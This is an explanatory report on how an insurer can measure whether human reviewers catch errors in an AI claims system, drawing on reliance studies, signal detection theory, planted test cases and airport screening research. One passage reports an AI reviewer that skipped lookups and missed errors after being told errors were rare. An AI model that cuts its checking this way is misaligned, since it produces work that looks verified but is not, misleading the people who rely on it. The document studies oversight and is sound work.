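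In an experiment in the 2023 study, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews, half of which it got wrong. Participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation switched to it in only 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. They mostly erred by ignoring good advice, and a manager worried only about rubber-stamping would not look for that error.

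An ordinary claims system cannot produce these measures, because it shows the recommendation as soon as the reviewer opens the file. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people in many real settings never make an independent decision before the AI becomes involved. The insurer can create one in a sampled trial:

1. The system picks files at random and hides the recommendation.
2. The reviewer records a decision.
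3. The system shows the recommendation, and the reviewer confirms or changes the decision.
4. A senior adjuster establishes the right answer without seeing either one.

The trial needs more files than a manager might expect. Suppose reviewers working alone get 90% of claims right, the AI gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The reviewer will be right and the AI wrong on only 4.5% of files (0.90 × 0.05), so collecting ten such cases would take about 220 files. If people and AI tend to find the same claims difficult, the trial would need more files.

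Asking for a first answer may also change how people treat the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people can anchor on their own first guess. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) compared ways of presenting advice to people checking whether two photographs showed the same person. Withholding the advice at first could reduce over-reliance, but it made people more likely to fail to follow correct advice, and overall performance stayed the same. A reviewer might therefore reject the AI's advice more often in the trial than in everyday work.

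### Agreement, influence and trust

Researchers have not settled on one measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and groups them by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten measured only whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, which is close to measuring the catch rate and the false override rate. Ten used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The other two measured whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

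Definitions of appropriate reliance can classify the same decision differently. Suppose a claims handler and the AI both wrongly refuse a claim at first, but the handler then reconsiders and pays it. An analyst who looks only at the advice and the final decision would call this appropriate reliance, while an analyst using Schemmer's measures would exclude it. A supplier's "appropriate reliance" score can therefore be compared with a published figure only if both count the same cases.

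Most of this research was also done outside workplaces such as claims departments. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. In 20 of the experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, at least part of the time. The benchmarks therefore come mostly from a procedure that real reviewers seldom follow.

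Agreement, another common measure, is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It is easy to misread. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, object that it ignores what the person thought beforehand. If a doctor's judgments match the AI's in 80% of cases before the doctor sees its answers and in 81% afterwards, the AI has changed almost nothing, despite the high agreement.

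The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. It measures the AI's influence but counts good and bad switches alike. The claims handler in the trial switched on 36 of 50 disagreements, and six of those switches were mistakes. The switch fraction of 72% doesn't separate those six from the other 30.

Campagner and colleagues applied a larger set of measures to four medical studies, covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence varied widely between tasks. When clinicians reading MRI scans gave a wrong first answer and the AI offered the right one, the odds that they kept their own answer were almost seven times the odds that they accepted the correction. They relied too little on good advice, a problem that the agreement rate alone would not have isolated.

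For decisions about amounts, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the gap between that figure and their first estimate. If a handler values a fire claim at $8,000, the AI recommends $12,000 and the handler settles on $11,000, the weight is 0.75. The weight doesn't show whether the move made the estimate more accurate. If the claim was worth $8,500, the handler went from $500 too low to $2,500 too high.

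Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and one can change without the other. A reviewer who distrusts the AI may still accept its answers because 11 minutes is not long enough to investigate a storm claim. Asking reviewers whether they trust the AI is easier than measuring reliance, but it can miss differences in what they do. In the hotel review experiment, people who saw only the AI's answer rated their trust at 4.45 out of 7, and people who also saw an explanation rated it at 4.40. But those who saw an explanation switched to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others.

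*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, similarly warns that confidence ratings can stay the same while people's reliance on the AI changes. Surveys are still useful once an audit finds that reviewers are missing errors, because asking them why may reveal a practical cause, such as a policy document that takes two minutes to load.

### Whether reviewers usually improve on the AI

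*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether an AI recommendation combined with a human check beats either one alone. It combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. One of the experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, shows both patterns: people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and people helped by the AI 69%.

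When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI. In a bird identification task run by the same researchers as the hotel review test, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, though the experiments did not test this directly.

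The claims team has reason to worry about this, because paying or refusing a claim means choosing between fixed options, and human-AI combinations did worse on such decisions than on tasks such as writing or drawing. If reviewers working alone would get fewer than 95% of claims right, the team also resembles the experiments in which people and AI together did worse than the AI alone. Few insurers are likely to know how accurate their reviewers are alone, but the reviewers' first answers in a sampled trial would show this.

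But the results varied greatly between experiments, and they came from tasks that researchers chose to study, often with participants who had no professional training. The systems tested are also old now. The average is therefore a poor reason to dismiss reviewers, though it is a good reason to measure what they add. An insurer may also want a reviewer for reasons other than accuracy, such as a legal duty or a customer's wish to have a person hear their case.

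Later work has qualified the earlier findings but not overturned them. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance, which agrees with the earlier comparison between people with AI and people alone. A 2026 meta-analysis of people working with large language models, cited in *From model failure to system harm* (2026), found possible benefits, but these depended on the task and much remained uncertain.

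Researchers also disagree about whether accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding in head scans. Each participant saw the same 50 cases in three sessions, once without AI advice, once with it, and once with advice that included annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were very unsure.

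*From model failure to system harm* also describes a different randomised study, of 457 clinicians, in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The two results are compatible, because an accurate AI gives people many chances to reject good advice and few to accept bad advice, while a biased one does the reverse. In the example week, the reviewers' unnecessary overrides led to 40 wrong decisions, and the AI errors they missed led to 20. For an insurer whose AI was wrong on all storm claims, accepting bad advice would be the greater risk.

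The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study ran a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice, and only ten papers included conditions that gave participants feedback on the right answers. With this feedback, people and AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone; without it, they scored 0.17 below.

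Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback alone, so feedback may not have caused the difference. Feedback is still worth an insurer's attention because claims reviewers get very little of it. Even when a customer complains, the complaint usually goes to a different department. Sending audited answers back to the reviewer who handled the file is cheap, and the insurer could test whether it helps by doing it for half the team.

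### How long reviewers take

A very short review can prove that nobody read the file. In the best-known example, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, for the news organisation ProPublica, March 2023) reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

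The software, PxDx, compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna would cover for it, and flagged mismatches for a doctor to deny. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. It also said that the software simply matched codes and did not use AI. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and allowed others to proceed. The ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked, because a court at that stage takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

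The 1.2-second figure is strong evidence that doctors did not examine individual records. Whether they should have depends on the reason for the denial. Reading the record would add little if the only question was whether two codes matched, but nobody could determine in 1.2 seconds whether a particular patient needed the test. If software can settle the question by matching codes, a doctor's signature on the result adds no judgment, though it may matter legally.

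The claims team's manager could ask experienced adjusters to review a sample of claims carefully and record their fastest times. If nobody can read a storm claim properly in under four minutes, a decision made in 20 seconds is worth checking. The minimum time should be lower for simple claims, such as windscreens. The manager should also look at individual times, because one file left open over lunch can raise the average enough to hide dozens of instant approvals.

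A long review is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been doing something else while the file was open. Once reviewers learn that four minutes is the minimum, they can also leave the file open that long without reading it.

In the head scan study, AI advice did not reduce reading time, though managers sometimes expect AI to make reviews faster. That study covered one medical task, and reviewing claims may be different. Still, if a team's review times fall sharply after it starts using AI, the team should be able to say which work it no longer does.

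### When the override rate falls

Suppose the claims team's override rate drops from 7% to 3% over a year. The reviewers could have learned which recommendations they used to reject unnecessarily, or the AI could have improved. In either case, the AI's supplier might argue that reviewers trust it more because they have seen it perform well. The reviewers could also have stopped checking. Here is how each explanation might look in a week of 1,000 claims.

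| | AI errors | Errors corrected | Right answers overridden | Override rate | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 50 | 30 | 40 | 7% | 940 |
| Reviewers stop making unnecessary overrides | 50 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 980 |
| Reviewers check less | 50 | 10 | 20 | 3% | 940 |
| The AI improves | 20 | 12 | 18 | 3% | 974 |

The careless team would be hard to spot even from its accuracy, which is still 94%. Its reviewers now let through 40 AI errors instead of 20, but they also make 20 fewer mistakes of their own. If the errors they let through are wrongful refusals, customers could be considerably worse off while both headline figures look stable or better.

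Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to rely too much on a highly capable system, which fits the older idea of learned carelessness. Berger and colleagues analysed individual decisions from three studies and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they received useful signals about its performance. Earned trust is therefore a more believable explanation for a falling override rate in a team that regularly learns how its decisions turned out. Raees and Papangelis note that few researchers have studied how reliance changes over time, so nobody can say how often a falling rate reflects earned trust and how often it reflects over-reliance.

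A manager can check which types of claim account for the fall in overrides. If reviewers have learned when to trust the AI, they should override less on windscreen claims, where it is nearly always right, and about as often as before on storm claims, where it still makes mistakes. An even fall across all types of claim, regardless of the AI's accuracy on each, looks more like inattention. The manager should also rule out other causes, such as a simpler mix of claims or a new form that reviewers must fill in after each override.

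A steady override rate can also be a warning sign. If the AI's error rate doubled to 10%, Reviewer A, working as before, would override about 9% of recommendations instead of 5%. If A's override rate stayed at 5%, A would be catching at most half of the errors instead of 80%.

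## Testing whether reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer could reach a catch rate of 100% by overriding every recommendation. On the claims team, that reviewer would correct all 50 errors but also reverse 950 right decisions. A catch rate therefore means little without the false override rate. Managers can use signal detection theory to calculate two separate measures from these rates: how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong recommendations from right ones, and how readily the reviewer overrides.

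### Sensitivity and caution

Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Caution is how much evidence of an error the reviewer wants before overriding a recommendation.

The theory treats evidence as noisy. A reviewer reading a file forms an impression of how doubtful the AI's recommendation looks. Wrong recommendations look more doubtful on average, but some correct ones look more doubtful than some wrong ones. A persuasive letter from the customer can make a correct refusal look wrong, and a wrong refusal can look correct if the plumber's report never reached the file. The reviewer overrides the AI when the doubt passes a certain level. A reviewer who lowers that level will catch more errors and override more correct recommendations, without getting better at telling the two apart.

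*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI. It argues that effective oversight requires people to reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Features of the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity or caution. On the claims team, examples would be a tight deadline (task), a screen that hides the policy wording (system) and inexperience with storm damage (person).

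Unfairness is harder to score because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose the AI refuses more storm claims in one district than in others. The insurer could define unfairness as giving different answers to customers with the same evidence, or as refusing valid claims more often in one district than in others. A reviewer who applied one standard might score badly against the other. The second standard also requires figures for many claims, so nobody could detect a breach from a single file. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something to monitor across many decisions.

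The two measures come from the same two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

d′, pronounced "d-prime", measures sensitivity, and the criterion measures caution. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. Spreadsheets include this function, which is NORM.S.INV in Excel. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often and so cannot tell them apart. A criterion of 0 means that the reviewer is as likely to miss an error as to override a right answer, and higher values mean more caution.

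Reviewer A, who caught 80% of the errors and overrode 1.1% of the right answers, has z values of 0.84 and −2.31, which give a d′ of 3.15 and a criterion of 0.73. Reviewer B, who caught 20% and overrode 4.2%, has z values of −0.84 and −1.73, which give a d′ of 0.89 and a criterion of 1.28. B is less sensitive than A and more cautious about overriding, although their override rates are the same. The team in the example week has a d′ of 1.98 and a criterion of 0.74, so it is about as cautious as A but much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

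### What to change for each reviewer

A manager who noticed that B caught only ten errors might tell B to override more often. The last two rows of this table show what the theory predicts B would do with A's caution, and then with A's sensitivity.

| | d′ | Criterion | Errors caught, of 50 | Right answers overridden, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3.15 | 0.73 | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewer B | 0.89 | 1.28 | 10 | 40 |
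| B, less cautious | 0.89 | 0.73 | 19 | 114 |
| B, more sensitive | 3.15 | 1.28 | 31 | 2 |

Telling B to override more would correct nine more errors but add 74 new ones. B needs training in the policy wording, more time per file or better information. Until that helps, B could pass doubtful files to a colleague instead of overriding them.

Reviewer A can already tell right answers from wrong ones, so the manager only has to decide how readily A should override the AI. With a criterion of 0.42, A would catch about 44 errors instead of 40 but override about 22 right answers instead of 10. A should keep the current criterion if every mistake costs the same, but switch to 0.42 if letting an AI error through costs the insurer and its customers five times as much as an unnecessary override.

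These projections assume that a reviewer's doubts vary as much for right recommendations as for wrong ones. An analyst cannot test that assumption with one pair of rates, but if reviewers also record how likely they think each recommendation is to be wrong, the analyst can calculate the two rates at several levels of doubt and check whether d′ stays the same. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z has no finite value there. If a reviewer overrides none of 950 right answers, the usual correction is to count half an override.

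### Planting cases with known answers

Planted cases let the insurer estimate the catch rate from errors that it already knows about. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, call them canaries and treat a missed one as direct evidence that someone's judgment has slipped. For the claims team, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose realistic errors. A senior adjuster collects mistakes that the AI has really made and notes how common each type is. The collection should include recommendations that overlook something, such as an extension to the policy, as well as ones that misstate a fact.
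2. Build the files. The adjuster prepares errors that range from subtle to blatant, and also files in which the AI's recommendation is right. A colleague works through each file to confirm the answer.
3. Insert the files blind. Software adds them to the ordinary queue at random times. Reviewers know that the insurer plants cases, but neither they nor their supervisors know which files are tests.
4. Stop them from taking effect. Whatever the reviewer decides, the software blocks the payment, the letter and any change to a customer's record. The insurer tests this block before it plants anything. If a reviewer tries to phone the customer, the software reveals the test and records what the reviewer was trying to find out.
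5. Give feedback. The reviewer learns the right answer and sees the evidence that settled it.
6. Refresh the set. An analyst retires files that nearly everyone catches or that reviewers have begun to recognise, and adds new types of error whenever the supplier updates the AI.

Researchers who test AI reviewers have worked on the same design problems. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI models and commercial review tools. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. People may have different blind spots, but an insurer that planted only false statements could not find out whether its reviewers also miss omissions.

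*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant. It spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, so that they were about as sparse as in real papers, and added a clean copy to count false alarms. The claims team also needs planted files with correct recommendations, so that it can count false alarms.

Instead of inventing whole files, the insurer could take a live claim and reverse the AI's recommendation before the reviewer sees it. This takes little work and leaves every document genuine. But a real customer is waiting for the decision, so the reviewer would then have to reconsider the claim with the AI's actual recommendation.

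Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to rate staff. A reviewer whose bonus depends on planted cases also has a reason to learn to recognise them, which doesn't help customers with real claims.

### What airports have learned

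Airports have decades of experience with planted cases. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer presses a button if they suspect a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the officer inspects the bag again without the added picture, because the bag could still contain a real weapon.

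The technique grew out of a 1990 law in which the US Congress directed the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of airport security. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996), written for that agency, predicted that without planted images, screeners would almost never see a real threat and would forget how to assess one, so their sensitivity would fall. They would also become reluctant to raise alarms, because nearly every alarm would be false and false alarms tend to have unpleasant consequences. A claims reviewer who hears about an override only when it was a mistake has the same reason to stop overriding.

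Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether scores on planted images reflect the ability to find real threats. They analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

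Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a moderate correlation (0.31) in one set of data and none in another. Their much larger study considerably strengthens the case for planted images, although it covers only one airport.

The same data show why an insurer should not assume that reviewers will catch real errors as often as planted ones. Screeners found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on planted images to find 90% of real threats.

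One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the machine had placed the object oddly or because no terrorist would hide it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% unrealistic when the machine projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it used a bag. The setting matters as much as the planted object, so a claims file with a convincing error in an implausible policy would also look fake.

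Screeners' scores at the airport also rose over the four years and bunched near the top, which made the scores less useful for telling screeners apart. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%.

The airport could not calculate d′ either, because it could not count false alarms. Its system recorded how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags were rightly rejected for containing too much liquid or a forgotten laptop. A screener could therefore have scored well just by rejecting more bags. The claims team can avoid this problem by recording a reason for every override.

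### From planted errors to real ones

An insurer whose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors can infer that they catch about 80% of real errors only if the planted errors resemble real ones, reviewers cannot spot the tests, and planting errors does not change how common reviewers think errors are.

Planted errors are hard to make realistic, because insurers learn about many AI errors only when a reviewer catches them. Planted cases built from those errors will be too easy. Litvak and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* both acknowledge that their planted errors may not match the mix in real papers. The insurer can improve the match by including errors that a senior adjuster found in a random audit of accepted files. It can also use that audit to check the planted-error results, as airports do with covert tests. If reviewers caught 80% of planted errors but only 60% of the real errors in an audited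 sample, the planted ones are probably too easy, and the insurer should estimate the catch rate from the audit.

Reviewers may recognise a test from a customer number in the wrong format or a photograph they have seen before. Cormier and Fobes proposed a way to check for this without relying on screeners to say so. They planned to compare how screeners responded to harmless planted images and to harmless images that arose naturally, since any difference would suggest that screeners could tell which were planted. The claims team could compare override rates on planted and real files where the AI was right. If reviewers override 10% of the planted files and 2% of the real ones, and the claims are equally difficult, they are probably reacting to the test. The insurer can also ask reviewers to flag files they suspect are planted, and give different reviewers different files so that they cannot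 warn one another.

Planting errors also makes them more common, and people search harder when they expect to find something. This changes the reviewers' task more when the AI is more accurate. Adding 20 planted errors to the team's 1,000 weekly claims would raise the share of errors from 5% to 6.9%, which few reviewers would notice. But if the AI made only five errors in 1,000 claims, the same 20 would raise the share about fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%.

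Airports want this effect because it keeps screeners alert. An insurer can deal with it by planting cases at a steady rate all year, so that reviewers are tested under their normal working conditions. A score from a single test week would be a poor guide to how a reviewer performs during the rest of the year.

Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues note that when a screener raises an alarm and the machine reports no planted image, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a claims reviewer who doubts a refusal and then learns that the file is not a test might drop a justified doubt. The insurer can avoid this by giving feedback at the end of the day, after the reviewer has decided on the real files, though this delays the reviewer's learning.

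An insurer that can't fully meet these conditions can still use planted cases to compare its reviewers, or to compare this year with last year, as long as everyone gets cases of similar difficulty. Scoring one reviewer fairly takes many more planted cases than scoring the team. The insurer should not tell a regulator that its reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors when its only evidence is planted cases.

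### Why reviewers miss more errors

Rare errors are easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. The research group later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. Looking for an object in a picture is simpler than judging an insurance claim, so the size of the effect may be different for claims.

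Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the effect to a shift toward more cautious responses. Some of that shift is reasonable, because when errors are rarer, a doubtful-looking recommendation is more likely to be right. A reviewer with A's sensitivity who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, counting all mistakes equally, would catch 74% of errors if 5% of recommendations were wrong but only 55% if 1% were. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness. But if a missed error means that a sick customer goes without treatment, the insurer wants reviewers to give missed errors more weight than other mistakes, and has to tell them so.

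Long periods of monitoring also lower the catch rate. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, described a study of airport screeners under heavy workload. The share of planted threats they found dropped by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that people in a laboratory simulation of video surveillance missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, but it is a weaker source because it is a press release reprinted by FMLink.

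The airport that Buser and colleagues studied moved screeners to another position about every 20 minutes. A claims reviewer spends 11 minutes on one file and has more to think about than a screener, so the insurer should not just copy that interval. It can compare reviewers' results on planted cases early and late in the day and schedule breaks accordingly.

A lower catch rate late in the day could mean that reviewers have become worse at spotting errors or more reluctant to report them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that common laboratory tests of sustained attention produce too few false alarms to separate the two. The claims team would have the same problem, since a good reviewer makes only about ten unnecessary overrides in 1,000 files. Combining several months of results for the whole team would help. If reviewers become worse at spotting errors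 in the afternoon, they probably need rest. If they only become more reluctant to report them, the cause may be simpler, such as the paperwork that follows each override.

The volume of work matters too. If the insurer sent the same five reviewers 2,000 claims a week, they would have less than six minutes for each. They would have to skip documents or choose which claims to read properly, and if the insurer left that choice to them, it would not know which claims nobody had read. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

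Very reliable systems also encourage learned carelessness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that caused a visible failure, or had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, in some cases because they ran only general checks that could not have exposed the problem. Wrong claim recommendations are silent defects, since a mistaken refusal looks just like a correct one.

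The same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first, then no longer thinking about it once the system had proved reliable. Others did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as a citation to an article that did not exist. Gaube and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues as evidence that people overseeing AI can miss inaccurate outputs and add errors of their own.

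What a manager tells reviewers about the AI may have a similar effect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial drafts by looking up figures. Of the 40 drafts, 30% contained an error. When the researchers told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. It caught every planted error when it checked all the relevant lines, so it missed errors because it skipped checks. People may respond differently, but an insurer could find out by comparing their results on planted cases before and after it announces a new accuracy figure.

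### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The causes above can change from one day to the next, but people who rely on AI may also forget, over years, how to do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As the machine takes over more of the routine work, operators get less of the practice they need for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents now have this effect on the people who oversee them.

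The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then used AI on some dates and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

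The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before.

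A drop of this size would matter to patients, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The doctors may have done worse because they were busier, as the centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers also did not know how many patients had adenomas, and a difference between the two groups of patients that the adjustment missed could explain part of the drop.

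Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 examinations to forget how to recognise a growth. They may have searched less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to its help. The detection rate cannot separate these explanations, which matters because lost skill calls for practice, while a lapse in attention might respond to a reminder or a slower schedule. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to keep working without AI and then give everyone the same recorded examinations with known answers.

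The claims team can measure reviewers' unaided skill using the answers they record in the sampled trial of reliance before seeing the AI's recommendation. The insurer should measure the team's unaided accuracy before introducing AI, or as soon as possible afterwards, and again every few months with new claims of the same types and difficulty. Reviewers should have their usual time for each claim, because rushing could lower their accuracy.

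Suppose the five reviewers each decide 40 claims and get 180 of the 200 right. A year later they get 170 right. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%, but with samples this size the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 11 points to a slight rise. The manager should wait for more results before concluding that the team has lost skill. The manager should also check whether the errors cluster in one type of claim, because a reviewer who now gets storm claims wrong without help will have trouble noticing when the AI gets them wrong.

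If accuracy keeps falling, a comparison group can help show whether AI is the cause. The insurer could randomly choose half the reviewers to work without AI one day a week, and test everyone on the same claims. If both halves decline equally, the claims may have become harder or the training worse. If only those who always use AI decline, they are probably losing skill through lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work for everyone who oversees AI, but do not establish how much is enough. With five reviewers, the insurer would need a long trial to find out, so it might do better to run one with other teams.

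## Explanations and the thresholds set for them

A wrong refusal looks like a right one on a reviewer's screen, so an insurer might ask its AI supplier to attach an explanation to each recommendation. People who oversee AI often want such explanations. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests and then design a better screen for the job. Insight into how the AI reached its decisions was one of four needs they identified. The study did not measure whether such insight would help participants find more wrong grades.

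### Four measures of explanation quality

A supplier who calls an explanation good could mean any of four things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Measure | What it means | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation matches what the AI computed | Compare the explanation's predictions with the AI's outputs |
| Simulatability | A reader can predict what the AI will recommend | Test readers on new cases with the AI's output hidden |
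| Satisfaction | Readers rate the explanation well | Average their ratings |
| Decision benefit | Reviewers catch more errors with the explanation, without rejecting many more right answers | Compare catch rates and false override rates with and without it |

Fidelity can be low because many explanations come from a second, simpler calculation. A common method for text, called LIME, makes many altered copies of a document with some words deleted and runs the AI on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the AI's output from the words that remain, and the screen highlights the words with the most weight. The formula only approximates the AI, and fidelity is a measure of how closely:

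Fidelity = cases where the explanation's formula gives the AI's answer ÷ all cases tested

Suppose a supplier explains the claims AI with a short rule that matches the AI's decision on 920 of 1,000 claims, a fidelity of 92%. But if the AI pays 800 of the 1,000 claims, a rule that always predicted payment would score 80%. The insurer should therefore score refusals separately. If the supplier's rule reproduces only 130 of the AI's 200 refusals, it fails to account for 35% of the decisions customers are most likely to question.

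A rule offered as an explanation can give the same answer as the AI without reflecting how the AI reached it. To check this, an analyst can remove the facts that the explanation names and run the AI again, then repeat the test with other facts chosen at random. If removing the named facts lowers the AI's refusal score from 0.90 to 0.40, but removing the random ones lowers it only to 0.85, the named facts probably led to the refusal.

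An explanation with perfect fidelity matches the model's computation exactly, but it can still be useless to a reviewer. For example, a printout of every weight in the model would have perfect fidelity, but no reviewer could read it in 11 minutes.

To measure simulatability, the insurer could have one group of reviewers study 20 claims with the AI's recommendations and explanations, and another group study the same claims with the recommendations alone. Both groups then predict what the AI will recommend on 100 new claims. If the first group gets 85 right and the second gets 70, the gain from the explanations is 15 percentage points. The new claims should not come with explanations, because a sentence beginning "refused because" would give away the answer.

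A reviewer who can predict the AI may still be unable to correct it. After studying the explanations, a reviewer might know that the AI refuses every claim with a missing receipt without knowing which of those customers are covered. Bansal and colleagues warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that testing whether people can guess a model's prediction can lead to the wrong conclusion about which explanation improves decisions.

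Satisfaction with explanations is the easiest thing to measure, usually as an average rating on a five- or seven-point scale. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave high ratings to heatmaps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI. These ratings don't show whether the clinicians would have noticed a wrong diagnosis. In one of Bansal's experiments, 53% of participants found human-written explanations useful, compared with 38% for software-generated ones, but the human-written ones did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

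Decision benefit can exist without the other three. Suppose the screen links every refusal to the policy's list of extensions. Reviewers might find the list annoying, and the AI might never have used it, but the link could still lead them to an extension that covers the claim. That would be enough for an insurer that only wants to catch errors, but not for one that has to tell a customer why the AI recommended refusal.

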